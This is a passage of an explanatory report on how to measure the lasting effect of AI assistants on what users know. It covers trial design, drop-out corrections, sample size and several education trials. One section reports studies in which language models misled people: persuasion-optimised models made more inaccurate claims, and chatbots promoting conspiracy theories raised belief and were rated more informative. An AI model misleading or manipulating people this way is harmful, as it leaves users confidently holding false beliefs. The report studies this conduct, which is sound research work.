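Corbett and Tangen's main trial adapted the conspiracy study's design and added the group it lacked. They recruited 375 people who believed at least one of the 16 psychology misconceptions and randomly divided them into three equal groups. The first discussed their most strongly held misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to challenge it. The second read a textbook-style passage on the same subject, about as long as the conversation. The third had the unrelated chat.

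Here is the result for the people who discussed their misconception, measured in three ways. The figures are points on the 100-point belief scale.

| | Fall since the start | Fall compared with unrelated chat | Fall compared with textbook passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 38.9 | 36.6 | 9.8 |
| After 10 days | 40.9 | 29.1 | 12.2 |
| After 2 months | 34.1 | 20.0 | 8.1 |

The two comparisons with other groups adjust for people's starting ratings. The comparisons made right after the session include all 375 people, but every other figure in the table includes only those who completed every survey.

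In the first column, the effect grew slightly between the session and the tenth day, but compared with the unrelated chat, it shrank by about a fifth. Among people who had discussed their misconception, the average belief rating barely changed, from 52 straight after the conversation to 50 ten days later. The unrelated-chat group fell from 85 to 78, which narrowed the gap. By two months, belief in that group, who had talked about dogs or firefighters, had fallen by about 40% of the 34-point drop in the first column.

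The last column shows that most of the benefit didn't depend on a conversation. After ten days, textbook readers were 16.9 points below the unrelated-chat group, which is 58% of the chatbot's effect. A company that compared its assistant only with an unrelated chat could advertise a 29-point effect without mentioning that a page of text produces more than half of it.

Corbett and Tangen conclude that the chatbot group's advantage over the textbook group lasted for ten days and that the two groups had converged by two months, with both still ahead of the unrelated-chat group. The evidence for convergence is weak. The gap was 8.1 points after two months, almost as large as the 9.8 points straight after the session. The two-month gap was not statistically significant, with an interval from 17.3 points in the chatbot's favor to 1.1 points in the textbook's. The interval is that wide because the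 researchers adjusted for making three comparisons between groups, which is good practice, but without the adjustment the gap would have been just significant by the usual test. The advantage may have faded, or it may have stayed about the same in a trial too small to measure it well. More people also dropped out of the unrelated-chat group than the other two, which makes the later comparisons with that group less certain.

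The textbook may not have been a completely fair comparison either. Its passages explained the science in detail but addressed the misconception only indirectly, while the chatbot directly addressed the person's own reasons. If the passages had begun by stating that the belief was wrong, the gap might have been smaller.

Average belief in the 15 misconceptions that each person had not discussed fell by 2.3 points among people who talked to the chatbot about their misconception, but it also fell by 2.3 points among textbook readers and 1.9 among people who had the unrelated chat. Without these comparison groups, the drop among chatbot users could have looked like a small gain in general scepticism. The conspiracy study did find that its effect spread to other beliefs. Corbett and Tangen suggest that the results differ because conspiracy theories often support one another, while a myth about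 the brain and a myth about lie detection have little in common. Facts about painkillers are probably more like the myths in this respect.

The trial's comparison of confidence doesn't work because participants weren't all rating their understanding of the same subject. Both groups that used AI were more confident than the textbook readers that they understood the topics discussed, and the researchers present this as a benefit of conversation. But average confidence was highest, at 80 out of 100, among people who had the unrelated chat, who could easily feel sure that they understood a discussion of cats and dogs.

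### A lasting change need not be a true one

A conversation can change people's beliefs lastingly and still make them less accurate. The persuasion trials of Hackenburg and colleagues show how this could happen. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, they instructed 19 language models to persuade people to adopt particular positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

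In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If the immediate effect was about 9 points, a conversation of a few minutes still had an effect of 3 or 4 points a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of the models' 466,769 claims, using another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. With the instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.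 They estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

When the researchers told a model to use made-up information in one test, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness seemed to depend on the number of claims, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. Whatever the reason it persuades, an assistant that supplies 25 claims in a conversation, a third of them false, can leave someone trying to learn about a subject with a strong and lasting impression that it was informative.

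These trials measured agreement with political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong, so the 36% to 42% doesn't measure how long false beliefs last. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to measuring that. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of the conspiracy experiments described earlier. Chatbots argued either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. They could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People also rated the chatbot as more informative when it was promoting the conspiracy theory.

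Accuracy had some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for it, a later correction could reverse the effect of arguing for it, and chatbots promoted conspiracy theories much less effectively when told to use only accurate information. But people misled by an assistant could still score better than a comparison group unless the score depended on the truth, as the Brier score does.

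### Fact-checks without a chatbot

Research on ordinary written fact-checks offers a rough benchmark for judging whether chatbots are the cause when much of an effect disappears within a month. Coppock and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 American election and asked participants about the same facts again in later surveys. They originally reported that 66% of a fact-check's effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

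Both figures were wrong. The researchers' later *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* gives 48.9% after a week and 34.3% after more than two weeks. The original percentages were left over from an earlier draft. A copying error in the code had also mixed up answers from different surveys, which made the longer-term result look statistically significant. The corrected interval for the share remaining after more than two weeks runs from −7% to 76%, so the effect could have disappeared.

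Even the 34.3% doesn't describe a typical fact-check. Only six issues had a third survey. For one, a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about children being separated from their families, the effect of the correction hardly faded. For the other five, no clear effect remained. The painkiller company should look at each statement separately for the same reason. An average retention ratio of one third could mean that users have partly forgotten everything, or that they firmly remember the maximum dose and have forgotten the rest.

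The results for chatbots look respectable against this benchmark. In Corbett and Tangen's trial, about 80% of the chatbot's effect, measured against an unrelated chat, remained after ten days and about 55% after two months. These studies differ in what people learned, how strongly they believed the opposite and what the comparison group did, so they can't show that lessons from a chatbot last longer than lessons from a fact-check. Corbett and Tangen's textbook group is better evidence on that question, because participants were randomly assigned to read or talk. Readers kept about 63% of their initial effect after ten days and 44% after two months. Those shares are lower than the chatbot's, but the margins of error are too wide for the difference to be strong evidence.

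The fact-checking and conspiracy studies were both published in leading journals with errors. In each case, the raw data made it possible to redo the analysis and find out how much the errors mattered. The painkiller company will analyse private data about its own product, so it can't count on outsiders to find its mistakes. A second analyst should redo the analysis from the raw answers, without seeing the first analyst's code or knowing which group used which version.

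### Choosing a comparison for the painkiller test

Besides the groups using versions A and B, the painkiller test needs at least one more group. A group given the official leaflet instead is a strong candidate, since the leaflet is free, accurate and already in the packet.

The company can't leave someone who urgently needs to know a safe dose without an answer for three weeks. It could run the larger comparison among paid volunteers with no pressing question, and randomly assign them to version A, version B, the leaflet or an unrelated chat. Suppose the average scores out of ten after three weeks are:

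| Group | Correct statements |
|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | 5.9 |
| Version A | 6.4 |
| Version B | 6.8 |
| Leaflet | 6.9 |

If these invented differences are larger than chance would explain, B informs people better than A does, and both are better than an unrelated chat. The company would be right to release B, but it would have no grounds to claim that B is better than the leaflet. B may still do more good if people would use it but leave the leaflet unread. This study can't show whether they would, because the company paid the volunteers to read.

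Four groups also allow six comparisons between pairs, and a company that reports only the one it prefers will usually find a flattering result. It should name the main comparison before the test begins, report all four averages, and adjust for the number of comparisons, as Corbett and Tangen did. More groups also mean fewer people in each. Dividing 2,000 volunteers into four groups instead of two reduces each group from 1,000 people to 500, which makes a difference as small as 0.4 statements harder to detect.

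## Sample size, drop-out and cost

The company has to decide how many people to recruit, which depends on the smallest difference it wants to be able to detect. In the running example, B beat A by 0.4 statements out of ten, or 0.2 SD, but the company can't know the true difference before the study. Suppose it would still switch to B for half that gain, which is 0.1 SD, or 20 more correct judgements per 100 users.

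### How many answers the company needs

Two groups will differ slightly by chance even if A and B are equally good. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of √(2/*n*) SD. Under the usual 5% rule, researchers accept a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to pass that threshold 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. If *d* is the effect size, then

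*d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 / d²*

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 392 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 per group.

A study that is too small also exaggerates the effects it detects. With 392 people per group and a true effect of 0.1 SD, the company would detect the effect only 29% of the time. The observed difference would have to be at least 0.14 SD to be statistically significant, so every positive result would overstate B's benefit by at least 40%.

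Much of the variation in final scores comes from what people already knew, so testing them before the conversation and adjusting for that score reduces the number of participants needed and makes the study cheaper. If the two scores have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, a required sample of 1,570 falls to about 801.

That correlation may be optimistic. It was 0.73 in Corbett and Tangen's pilot study, but that study used the same statements both times. In the Delhi video study, the correlation between sessions was only 0.24, which would reduce the required sample only from 1,570 to 1,480. Repeating the same statements raises the correlation but also shows people what to look for in the conversation. Using more statements also raises the correlation, because a single lucky guess then matters less.

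The formula also assumes that each person was randomly assigned individually. In the Turkish mathematics trial, everyone in a classroom got the same treatment, and the 2,848 exam results came from only 44 classrooms. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data with methods designed for small numbers of classrooms. The estimated loss from practising with plain GPT-4 stayed the same, but its p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero) rose from about 0.02 to 0.11. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5 on a 100-point scale. The 17% drop in exam scores is therefore much weaker evidence of harm than it first appeared.

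For the same reason, the painkiller company should count users rather than conversations. If it switched everyone between A and B on alternate days, it would have to count days instead, and a 20-day study would be small however many people used the assistant.

### The bill

If 70% of participants return after three weeks, the company has to recruit 801 / 0.7, or about 1,144 people per group. Assume that it pays $5 for the first session and $3 for the second:

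*2 × (1,144 × $5 + 801 × $3) ≈ $16,200*

This excludes recruitment fees, staff and the pharmacists who check the answers. The payments are reasonable for short sessions. Churina and colleagues paid $10 an hour in the Althea experiment, where the median session took 14 minutes. At that rate, $5 covers half an hour.

| Smallest effect worth detecting | Answers needed per group | People to recruit per group | Payments for two groups |
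|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 200 | 286 | $4,100 |
| 0.1 SD | 801 | 1,144 | $16,200 |
| 0.05 SD | 3,203 | 4,576 | $65,000 |

All three rows assume the pre-test correlation of 0.7. Without a pre-test, the study in the middle row would cost about $32,000.

A gain of 0.05 SD is one extra correct judgement for every ten users. This could easily matter for an assistant with millions of users, but few teams would spend $65,000 to check each small change.

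Testing more versions also costs more. Ten versions would cost about $81,000 with groups large enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD. Comparing every pair would mean 45 comparisons, and a simple correction for that many would require about 2.1 times as many people, raising the cost to roughly $174,000. Comparing nine new versions only with the current one would need a smaller correction, for nine comparisons, and cost about $135,000. A company that tested one new version against the old one every week would spend about $845,000 a year.

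For that money, it would get one average difference per study, and no reliable verdict on any single conversation.

### Why drop-out can mislead

Recruiting extra people makes up for the number of missing answers, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more likely to drop out. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, and in each group half the users would score 5.4 on the delayed test and half would score 7.4, for a true average of 6.4. With version A, 70% of each half return. Version B is more demanding, which discourages some of the weaker users and interests the stronger ones, so 60% of the low scorers and 80% of the high scorers return.

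Both groups have a return rate of 70%, but A's average is 6.40 and B's is 6.54. This false gain of 0.14 statements is 70% of the effect the company is looking for. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the margin of error much smaller but would not remove the false gain.

The company could save money by sending the test to its ordinary users without paying them. If 10% answered, it would have to invite about 8,010 people per group, which would be easy for a large company. But the result would describe only people who answer such messages, and a slight difference between versions in who answers could easily shift the result by more than 0.1 SD.

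People can also leave before the delay begins. In the first of the two experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy*, between 3.6% and 15.1% of people dropped out during the session, depending on what the AI did and how people talked to it. When the AI used evidence tailored to the person's claim, 5.8% left if they talked to it on an ordinary survey page and 15.1% left if they used a chat window. Comparing only the people who finished would therefore compare patient chat-window users with a broader group of survey-page users.

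The company should record everyone from random assignment onward and report how many people dropped out of each group at each stage. It should also compare the pre-test scores of those who returned between groups. In the invented example, B's returners would probably have higher pre-test scores than A's, so this comparison would reveal the problem even though the return rates are equal.

### Trimming the group that kept more people

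One way to handle unequal return rates is to calculate how much the missing people could have changed the result. Lee (2008) developed a method for this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, which studied whether Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Lee could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the program affected who had a job.

The Althea experiment shows how the method works. Ten days after the first session, 74.5% of the guided group returned, compared with 45.8% of the people who had checked claims themselves on the web. Assume that everyone who would return after checking claims alone would also return after using the guided assistant. The guided group's returners then include some people who would have stayed away if they had been in the other group. Their share is

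*(74.5 − 45.8) / 74.5 = 38.5%*

Nobody knows which of the guided group's returners would not have returned from the other group. The method therefore removes the top 38.5% of the guided group's scores to get the lowest possible average for the rest, then removes the bottom 38.5% instead to get the highest. Subtracting the other group's full average from each trimmed average gives the Lee bounds, which apply only to people who would return from either group.

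Churina and colleagues have not published these bounds, but the spread implied by their test statistics allows a rough calculation. Trimming would put the guided group's accuracy on new claims between about 39% and 80%, compared with 77% for the self-search group, who had checked claims alone. The benefit of checking alone could then range from slightly negative to nearly 40 percentage points, before allowing for chance. Lee's method also requires random assignment, and the self-search group was not randomly assigned, so this range covers only part of the uncertainty.

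Churina and colleagues removed the top 38.5% of scorers from the self-search group, although it had kept fewer people than the guided group. This reduced its average from 77.1% to 63.0%, which was still higher than the guided group's 58.7%, but no longer clearly so. The average could have been lower still, although they call this a worst case. If the self-search group had kept as many people as the guided group and all the extra returners had scored zero, its average would have been about 47%.

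The other check is more informative. The people who didn't return would have had to average between 43% and 48% for the advantage to disappear, which is lower than any group's actual score. So drop-out alone probably doesn't explain the advantage.

Lee bounds depend on the difference between the two groups' return rates, not on how many people are missing overall. At one point in the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but almost equal shares of the two groups had jobs, so the bounds on the program's effect were narrow, at 4.2% to 4.3%.

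The range of possible effects widens quickly when return rates differ between groups. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some people did not produce the work to be assessed. On one task the estimated effect was −4.96, and trimming 24% of the control group gave bounds of −7.01 to −3.34, so the effect was negative at both bounds. On another task the estimate was +0.77, but trimming 29% gave bounds of −1.58 to +1.90, so the effect could have been negative or positive.

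Suppose that in the painkiller test, 72% of A's users return and 68% of B's do. The company would then trim 5.6% of A's answers. If scores follow a bell curve, this moves A's average by 0.12 SD in either direction, which is more than the effect the company hopes to detect. With return rates of 70.5% and 69.5%, the average would move by only about 0.04 SD. Keeping the return rates nearly equal can therefore matter more than raising both.

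The method assumes that the version people get affects everyone's willingness to return in the same direction. The earlier example with equal return rates breaks this assumption, because B made weak users less likely to return and strong users more likely to. Lee's formula would trim nothing there and leave all of the bias in place.

The company can make a weaker assumption by doing the calculation separately for different kinds of user. The assumption then allows B to discourage beginners and encourage experts, as long as it affects everyone within each kind in the same direction. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) recommends this approach for such cases, and *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that using people's characteristics can also narrow the range.

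### Weighting the people who stayed

A different approach is to give more weight to returning users from groups with more drop-out. Suppose a study has 100 users over 50 and 100 younger ones. Eighty of the older users return and score 7 on average, while 50 of the younger ones return and score 6 on average. The plain average is 6.6, because older users are overrepresented. If each older returner counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each younger one 1/0.5 = 2 times, each age group counts as 100 users again and the average is 6.5.

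In practice, researchers estimate each person's chance of returning from many characteristics, including their pre-test score. This works if people with the same characteristics are equally likely to return regardless of how they would score on the follow-up test. It fails if, for example, someone who has forgotten everything stays away out of embarrassment while another person of the same age and with the same pre-test score returns. Researchers can't rule this out with data on the people who returned, however much they have.

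### Assuming that the missing did worse

Researchers can also fill in the missing scores, which is called imputation. A statistical model predicts each score from the person's earlier answers, with some random variation so that the predictions don't look more certain than they are. Researchers repeat this many times and combine the results. They can then lower the predicted scores to see how far they would have to fall before the conclusion changed.

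Suppose B leads A by 0.2 statements and 30% of each group is missing. If B's missing users did worse than predicted but A's did not, B's average falls by 30% of the shortfall. The lead disappears once the shortfall reaches 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67 statements, or a third of an SD, and it stops being statistically significant sooner. A difference that large is possible if B annoyed people, but not very likely if the two versions look the same to users. Applying the same shortfall to both groups would test very little, because the lead would stay at 0.2.

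Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied checks of this kind to Corbett and Tangen's trial, in which a chatbot challenged a misconception about psychology. After two months, 88% of the chatbot group responded, compared with 92% of the textbook readers and 80% of those who had an unrelated chat. The researchers found no sign that people's earlier beliefs affected whether they responded.

The main result held when the researchers analysed everyone who had answered at least one follow-up. After two months, belief in the misconception was 20.8 points lower in the chatbot group than in the unrelated-chat group, and weighting people by their chance of returning gave the same difference. When the researchers shifted one group's imputed answers at a time by up to 30 points in either direction, the chatbot's advantage over the unrelated chat still shrank between the session and the two-month survey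 in every case.

Drop-out is unlikely to account for the whole two-month advantage. If the missing fifth of the unrelated-chat group believed the misconception 30 points less than predicted, that group's average would fall by 6 points. If the missing 12% of the chatbot group believed it 30 points more than predicted, that group's average would rise by 3.6 points. Together, these errors would reduce the advantage by 9.6 points, leaving about 11.

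Missing answers have a greater effect on the explanation for why the advantage shrank. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues attribute about 62% of the shrinkage to falling belief in the unrelated-chat group, rather than to the chatbot group returning to its old belief. In their least favorable scenario for the missing answers, the figure drops to 39%.

The chatbot group's advantage over the textbook group is less certain. After two months, it was between 7.5 and 8.2 points in all five statistical models the researchers tried, but the p-values ranged from 0.025 to 0.080. If the missing members of the chatbot group had scored 30 points lower than predicted, the advantage would have fallen from 8.2 points to under 5.

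### Getting people to come back

These corrections all rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check, so it is better to reduce drop-out than to correct for it. The evidence on how to do this is poor. *Strategies that might help to encourage people to continue to participate*, a review by the medical research organization Cochrane, covers 81 experiments on keeping people in trials, with over 100,000 participants. None of its 52 comparisons had high-certainty evidence behind it. There was moderate support for combining a payment with a reminder or advance notice, and for giving people a pen when they joined. Adding a diary to the usual follow-up seemed to reduce retention. Most of these experiments involved postal questionnaires about health, so the results may not apply to an online test.

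Paying participants probably reduces drop-out. *Interventions to improve recruitment and retention in clinical trials* summarises an earlier review, *Strategies to improve retention in randomised trials* (Brueton, Tierney and colleagues, 2014). According to that summary, adding a payment raised the response to questionnaires by 18% in relative terms, and larger payments raised it by 12% compared with smaller ones. There was no clear evidence that shorter questionnaires got a better response, though a short test still costs less and takes less of people's time.

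A guaranteed payment may also reduce drop-out more than a chance of a big one. Cantrell, Ichimiya and colleagues (2025), in *Testing certain and uncertain incentives on study retention*, found that a small guaranteed payment kept more young adults in an online study than a lottery did. Offering both was not significantly better than offering the guaranteed payment alone.

Among people who already do online studies for money, the rate of pay may have little effect on drop-out. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* describes an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person was asked to complete five sessions, for £6 an hour, £9 an hour, or £9 an hour plus a bonus for finishing. Pay made no significant difference to completion, but the schedule did. When sessions were a week apart, 80% of people completed all five, compared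 with 50% when they were four weeks apart. The four-week schedule also took 16 weeks in total instead of four, so the lower completion could be due to the longer gaps, the longer study, or both. If the same proportion dropped out at each four-week gap, about 84% returned each time, which suggests that 70% is a cautious assumption for a single follow-up on Prolific.

A study can keep most of its participants even over a long delay. *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* reports that 254 of 331 people, or 77%, returned after about a year. Almost everyone who was still active on Prolific took part, so most of the drop-out came from people who had stopped using it.

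*How do trial teams plan for retention during the design stage* found that reminders were the most common retention method in the plans it reviewed, but the evidence that they work is very uncertain. They cost almost nothing, so the company should send them anyway, with the same timing and wording for both groups.

If doubling the second payment to $6 raised the return rate from 70% to 80%, the study would cost about $19,600 instead of $16,200. Recruiting more people at the start would be a cheaper way to get the extra answers, but a higher return rate also makes the result depend less on guesses about the people who left. That is usually worth more than a slightly smaller margin of error.

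### How repeated surveys change people

The participants who are easiest to keep may be unlike the assistant's ordinary users. In the Prolific experiment, previous experience on the site was the strongest predictor of staying in the study. In the year-long study, older people and women were more likely to return. If a company runs several surveys, the last one may mainly measure what experienced survey-takers learn from the assistant.

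The surveys can also change the people who stay, which researchers call panel conditioning. The testing effect is one example. People who expect another test may also pay more attention to the conversation, and they may learn to avoid answers that lead to extra questions. Repeating false statements can make them more believable, so the company should give everyone the correct answers, but only after the last test.

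Giving a random half of the participants only the last test would measure panel conditioning, but detecting an overall difference of 0.2 SD between people who had taken the earlier surveys and people who had not would take about 392 people in each group. Finding out whether the surveys helped B's users more than A's is much harder, because it means comparing two noisy differences. Detecting a gap of 0.1 SD between those differences takes four times as many people in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and would cost about $65,000 under the earlier assumptions. It would be cheaper to reduce panel conditioning by surveying people less often.

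### Fixing the analysis in advance

Suppose the company calculates four scores, such as the Brier score, discernment, the AUC and a recall score, at three delays, making 12 comparisons between A and B. If the two versions were identical and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The scores overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Separate results for men, women, beginners and frequent users would raise it further.

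Researchers guard against this by preregistering a study, which means publishing a dated plan before they see any results. The plan matters even with a single outcome, because reasonable analyses of the same data can fall on different sides of the 5% significance threshold. For example, *Dialogues on Democracy* tested whether tailored conversations reduced belief that fraud had changed the 2020 election result. The reduction was 3.68 points (p = 0.052) in one preregistered model and 3.73 points (p = 0.003) in the model presented as the main result. Only the second is statistically significant at the 5% level.

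Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's advantage over the textbook had stayed the same for two months. The data supported this if a change of up to 7.5 points counted as "the same", but not if the limit was 5 points. They had chosen the limits after the data were available, so they reported both results and called the analysis exploratory.

In its plan, the painkiller company could name one main result, the difference in Brier score between A and B three weeks after the conversation, adjusted for the pre-test and including everyone who answered. It should also set the number of people to recruit, the reasons for excluding anyone, and the checks for drop-out. Without a fixed number, someone could keep recruiting until B happened to be ahead. The company can still look at the other 11 comparisons, but if one is surprising, it should repeat the study with new people before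 acting on the result. Repeating the study would cost another $16,000 at these prices.

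## Following users through ordinary use, and protecting their privacy

A trial of one conversation can show what people believe about painkillers three weeks later, but many users keep coming back. Over a year, the same person may ask about a sore back, a child's fever, a tax form and then ibuprofen again. To measure how these conversations together affect people's beliefs, the company has to follow a cohort, a group of users it tests repeatedly over months.

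### What months of use can add

Members of a cohort choose their own topics. A parent who asks about a child's fever needs the answer, and may remember it better than a paid volunteer who discusses headaches because a researcher asked them to.

A cohort also captures repeated use. A later conversation can remind the user of a half-forgotten fact or contradict it. Some assistants also keep notes on their users, so their answers may depend on earlier conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot was given a summary of earlier sessions for some participants, a summary of a survey they had filled in for others, and no information about the rest. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. But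 everyone talked to a chatbot, so the effect of repeated exposure was estimated from before-and-after comparisons, and answering the same questions every day could explain some of the changes.

Other effects may take months to appear, so a single conversation is too short to show them. A user who keeps getting correct answers may stop reading medicine leaflets and end up knowing less about medicines they never asked about. Another user may get better at asking questions.

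The test is harder to write when users choose their own subjects. Choosing statements from the user's first message is not enough for a cohort, because by the second conversation the version of the assistant may have influenced what the user asks. If version B's first answer settles every question about painkillers, its users will move on to other subjects and get different tests from version A's users. The company could instead choose each person's subjects from what they asked in the month before they were assigned a version, and add some statements that everyone judges.

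### Heavy users and changing models

The easiest analysis of a cohort compares people who use the assistant a lot with people who hardly use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes such a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona whose schools had an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. As Barshay warns, the heavier users may just have been more motivated, in which case they would have scored higher even without Goblins. Researchers can adjust for earlier test scores, but school records don't contain a reliable measure of motivation.

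The bias can also go the other way. People who find medicines confusing may ask about them most often, which would make a helpful assistant look useless.

The assistant will probably also change during the study. Suppose the cohort's average score rises from 6.2 to 6.6 between January and June, and the company introduced a new model in April. The new model could have caused the increase, but so could months of use, repeated testing or a news story about paracetamol. Recording which model produced each answer helps only a little, because people who used the assistant in May may differ from people who used it only in February.

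The company could keep a random group on the old model throughout the study to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time, but this would be hard to justify if the new model corrected a dangerous error. If everyone gets the updates, the study measures the effect of the assistant as the company maintained it over those months. That result is useful but may not apply to next year's model.

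### Random access, encouragement and staggered rollout

Random assignment solves the problem of heavy and light users in studies lasting months, as it does in studies lasting minutes. The most direct design is random access, in which researchers choose at random who gets the assistant. It suits a new product with a waiting list. People without access can still use a rival assistant, so the study compares having this product with whatever people would do without it.

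A company can't easily take an assistant away from people who already have it, but it can randomly encourage some of them to use it. Suppose it sends half of its users a message suggesting that they ask about any medicine they take. Over the next three months, 30% of them do, compared with 10% of the users who got no message. The average scores on a later test are 6.46 and 6.40. The message raised the average by only 0.06 statements, but it changed what only 20% of people did, so

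*effect on those who asked because of the message = 0.06 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.3 statements*

This calculation assumes that the message affects scores only by leading people to ask the assistant. If it also prompts some of them to read the leaflet, the estimate of the assistant's effect will include any effect of the leaflet. The calculation also assumes that the message puts nobody off asking. The result applies only to people who asked because of the message, not to those who would have asked anyway or never would.

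An encouragement design needs a very large sample. With an SD of 2 statements, detecting a difference of 0.06 statements (0.03 SD) would take about 17,400 people per group, compared with about 700 per group to detect a difference of 0.3 statements directly.

The difference between offering a tool and using it also matters in schools. *One Click Away* describes a two-year experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Assigning students to it raised their mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and the estimated effect of a full year of active participation was up to 0.14 SD. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor should use the lower estimates, because they include students who ignore it. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the chatbot may have added little. Almost every student tried it, but the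 typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised.

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets access, but in random order. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and role-plays with simulated business partners. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. They then compared how much exam results had changed from earlier years in each group. Students took these exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision.

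Scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes that started early (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The interval is wide because the learning analysis covers only 44 class-terms during the experiment. Li and colleagues also excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams had changed meaningfully. They had announced this rule in advance, and without it the comparison with earlier years would mean little. But a new AI tool can lead an instructor to change the exam, so the rule may have removed different kinds of classes from the two groups.

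Course evaluations did not detectably improve (−0.11 SD, interval −0.31 to 0.10), so a university that judged the tools by those ratings would have seen no benefit.

A staggered rollout loses its comparison group as soon as the second group gets access. With a delay of one term, it can't measure effects that take a year to appear. To measure those, the company would have to make some users wait a year.

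### The Maryland trial

A trial at the University of Maryland found the opposite of Li's result. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (not the team that ran the fraction trials), evaluated a study assistant that runs on GPT-4o and answers questions from a course's materials. The university wanted to know how it affected students before offering it to all 40,000 of them. In the fall of 2025, the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their classes, which had 2,379 students in all.

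Among classes of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower than students without it. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, who are usually the first in their family to go to college.

As with the Turkish classrooms, the margin of error depends on the number of instructors (30), not the number of students (2,379). A few strict graders in one group could produce much of the difference. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, with a p-value below 0.10. If the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, as this usually means, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student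 Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 figure.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that, by the paper's own figures, only about 15% of students with access ever tried the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose about 0.37/0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD each. That would move an average student below 99% of the class, which isn't believable for a tool that many of them opened only once.

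Access could also have affected students who never opened the assistant. For example, instructors who expected it to answer questions might have set fewer online activities, which would lower recorded participation regardless of what students did. If access didn't affect these students, much of the difference is probably due to chance. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the paper's ten authors, told Inside Higher Ed that the study had produced no clear findings. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding back the wider release.

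The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guides students towards an answer instead of giving it, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests.

Final grades are a poor substitute for a delayed test of knowledge. They can combine exams with homework and participation, and the instructors who award them knew whether their class had the assistant. If students lose marks for missing an online quiz, lower participation reduces their grades even when they know just as much. Grades also don't show what students remember next term, or how confident they are in their mistakes.

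Grades can also stay level while learning changes. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) found only small and unreliable changes in grades after ChatGPT's release in courses where AI could do more of the work. It notes that instructors may have adapted their courses, which could hide an effect on students.

Li and colleagues attribute their better result to letting instructors design the tools. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it because no group of classes used a standard tool. Their supervised exams are much closer to an unaided test than Maryland's grades are.

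### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI has the users to study learning on a scale that no university can match. In March 2026, it announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research group at Stanford. The suite has five parts:

- System instructions, written in ordinary language, change how the model behaves, for example by making it give hints before answers.
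- Classifiers find "learning moments" in real conversations, after the removal of identifying details, and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
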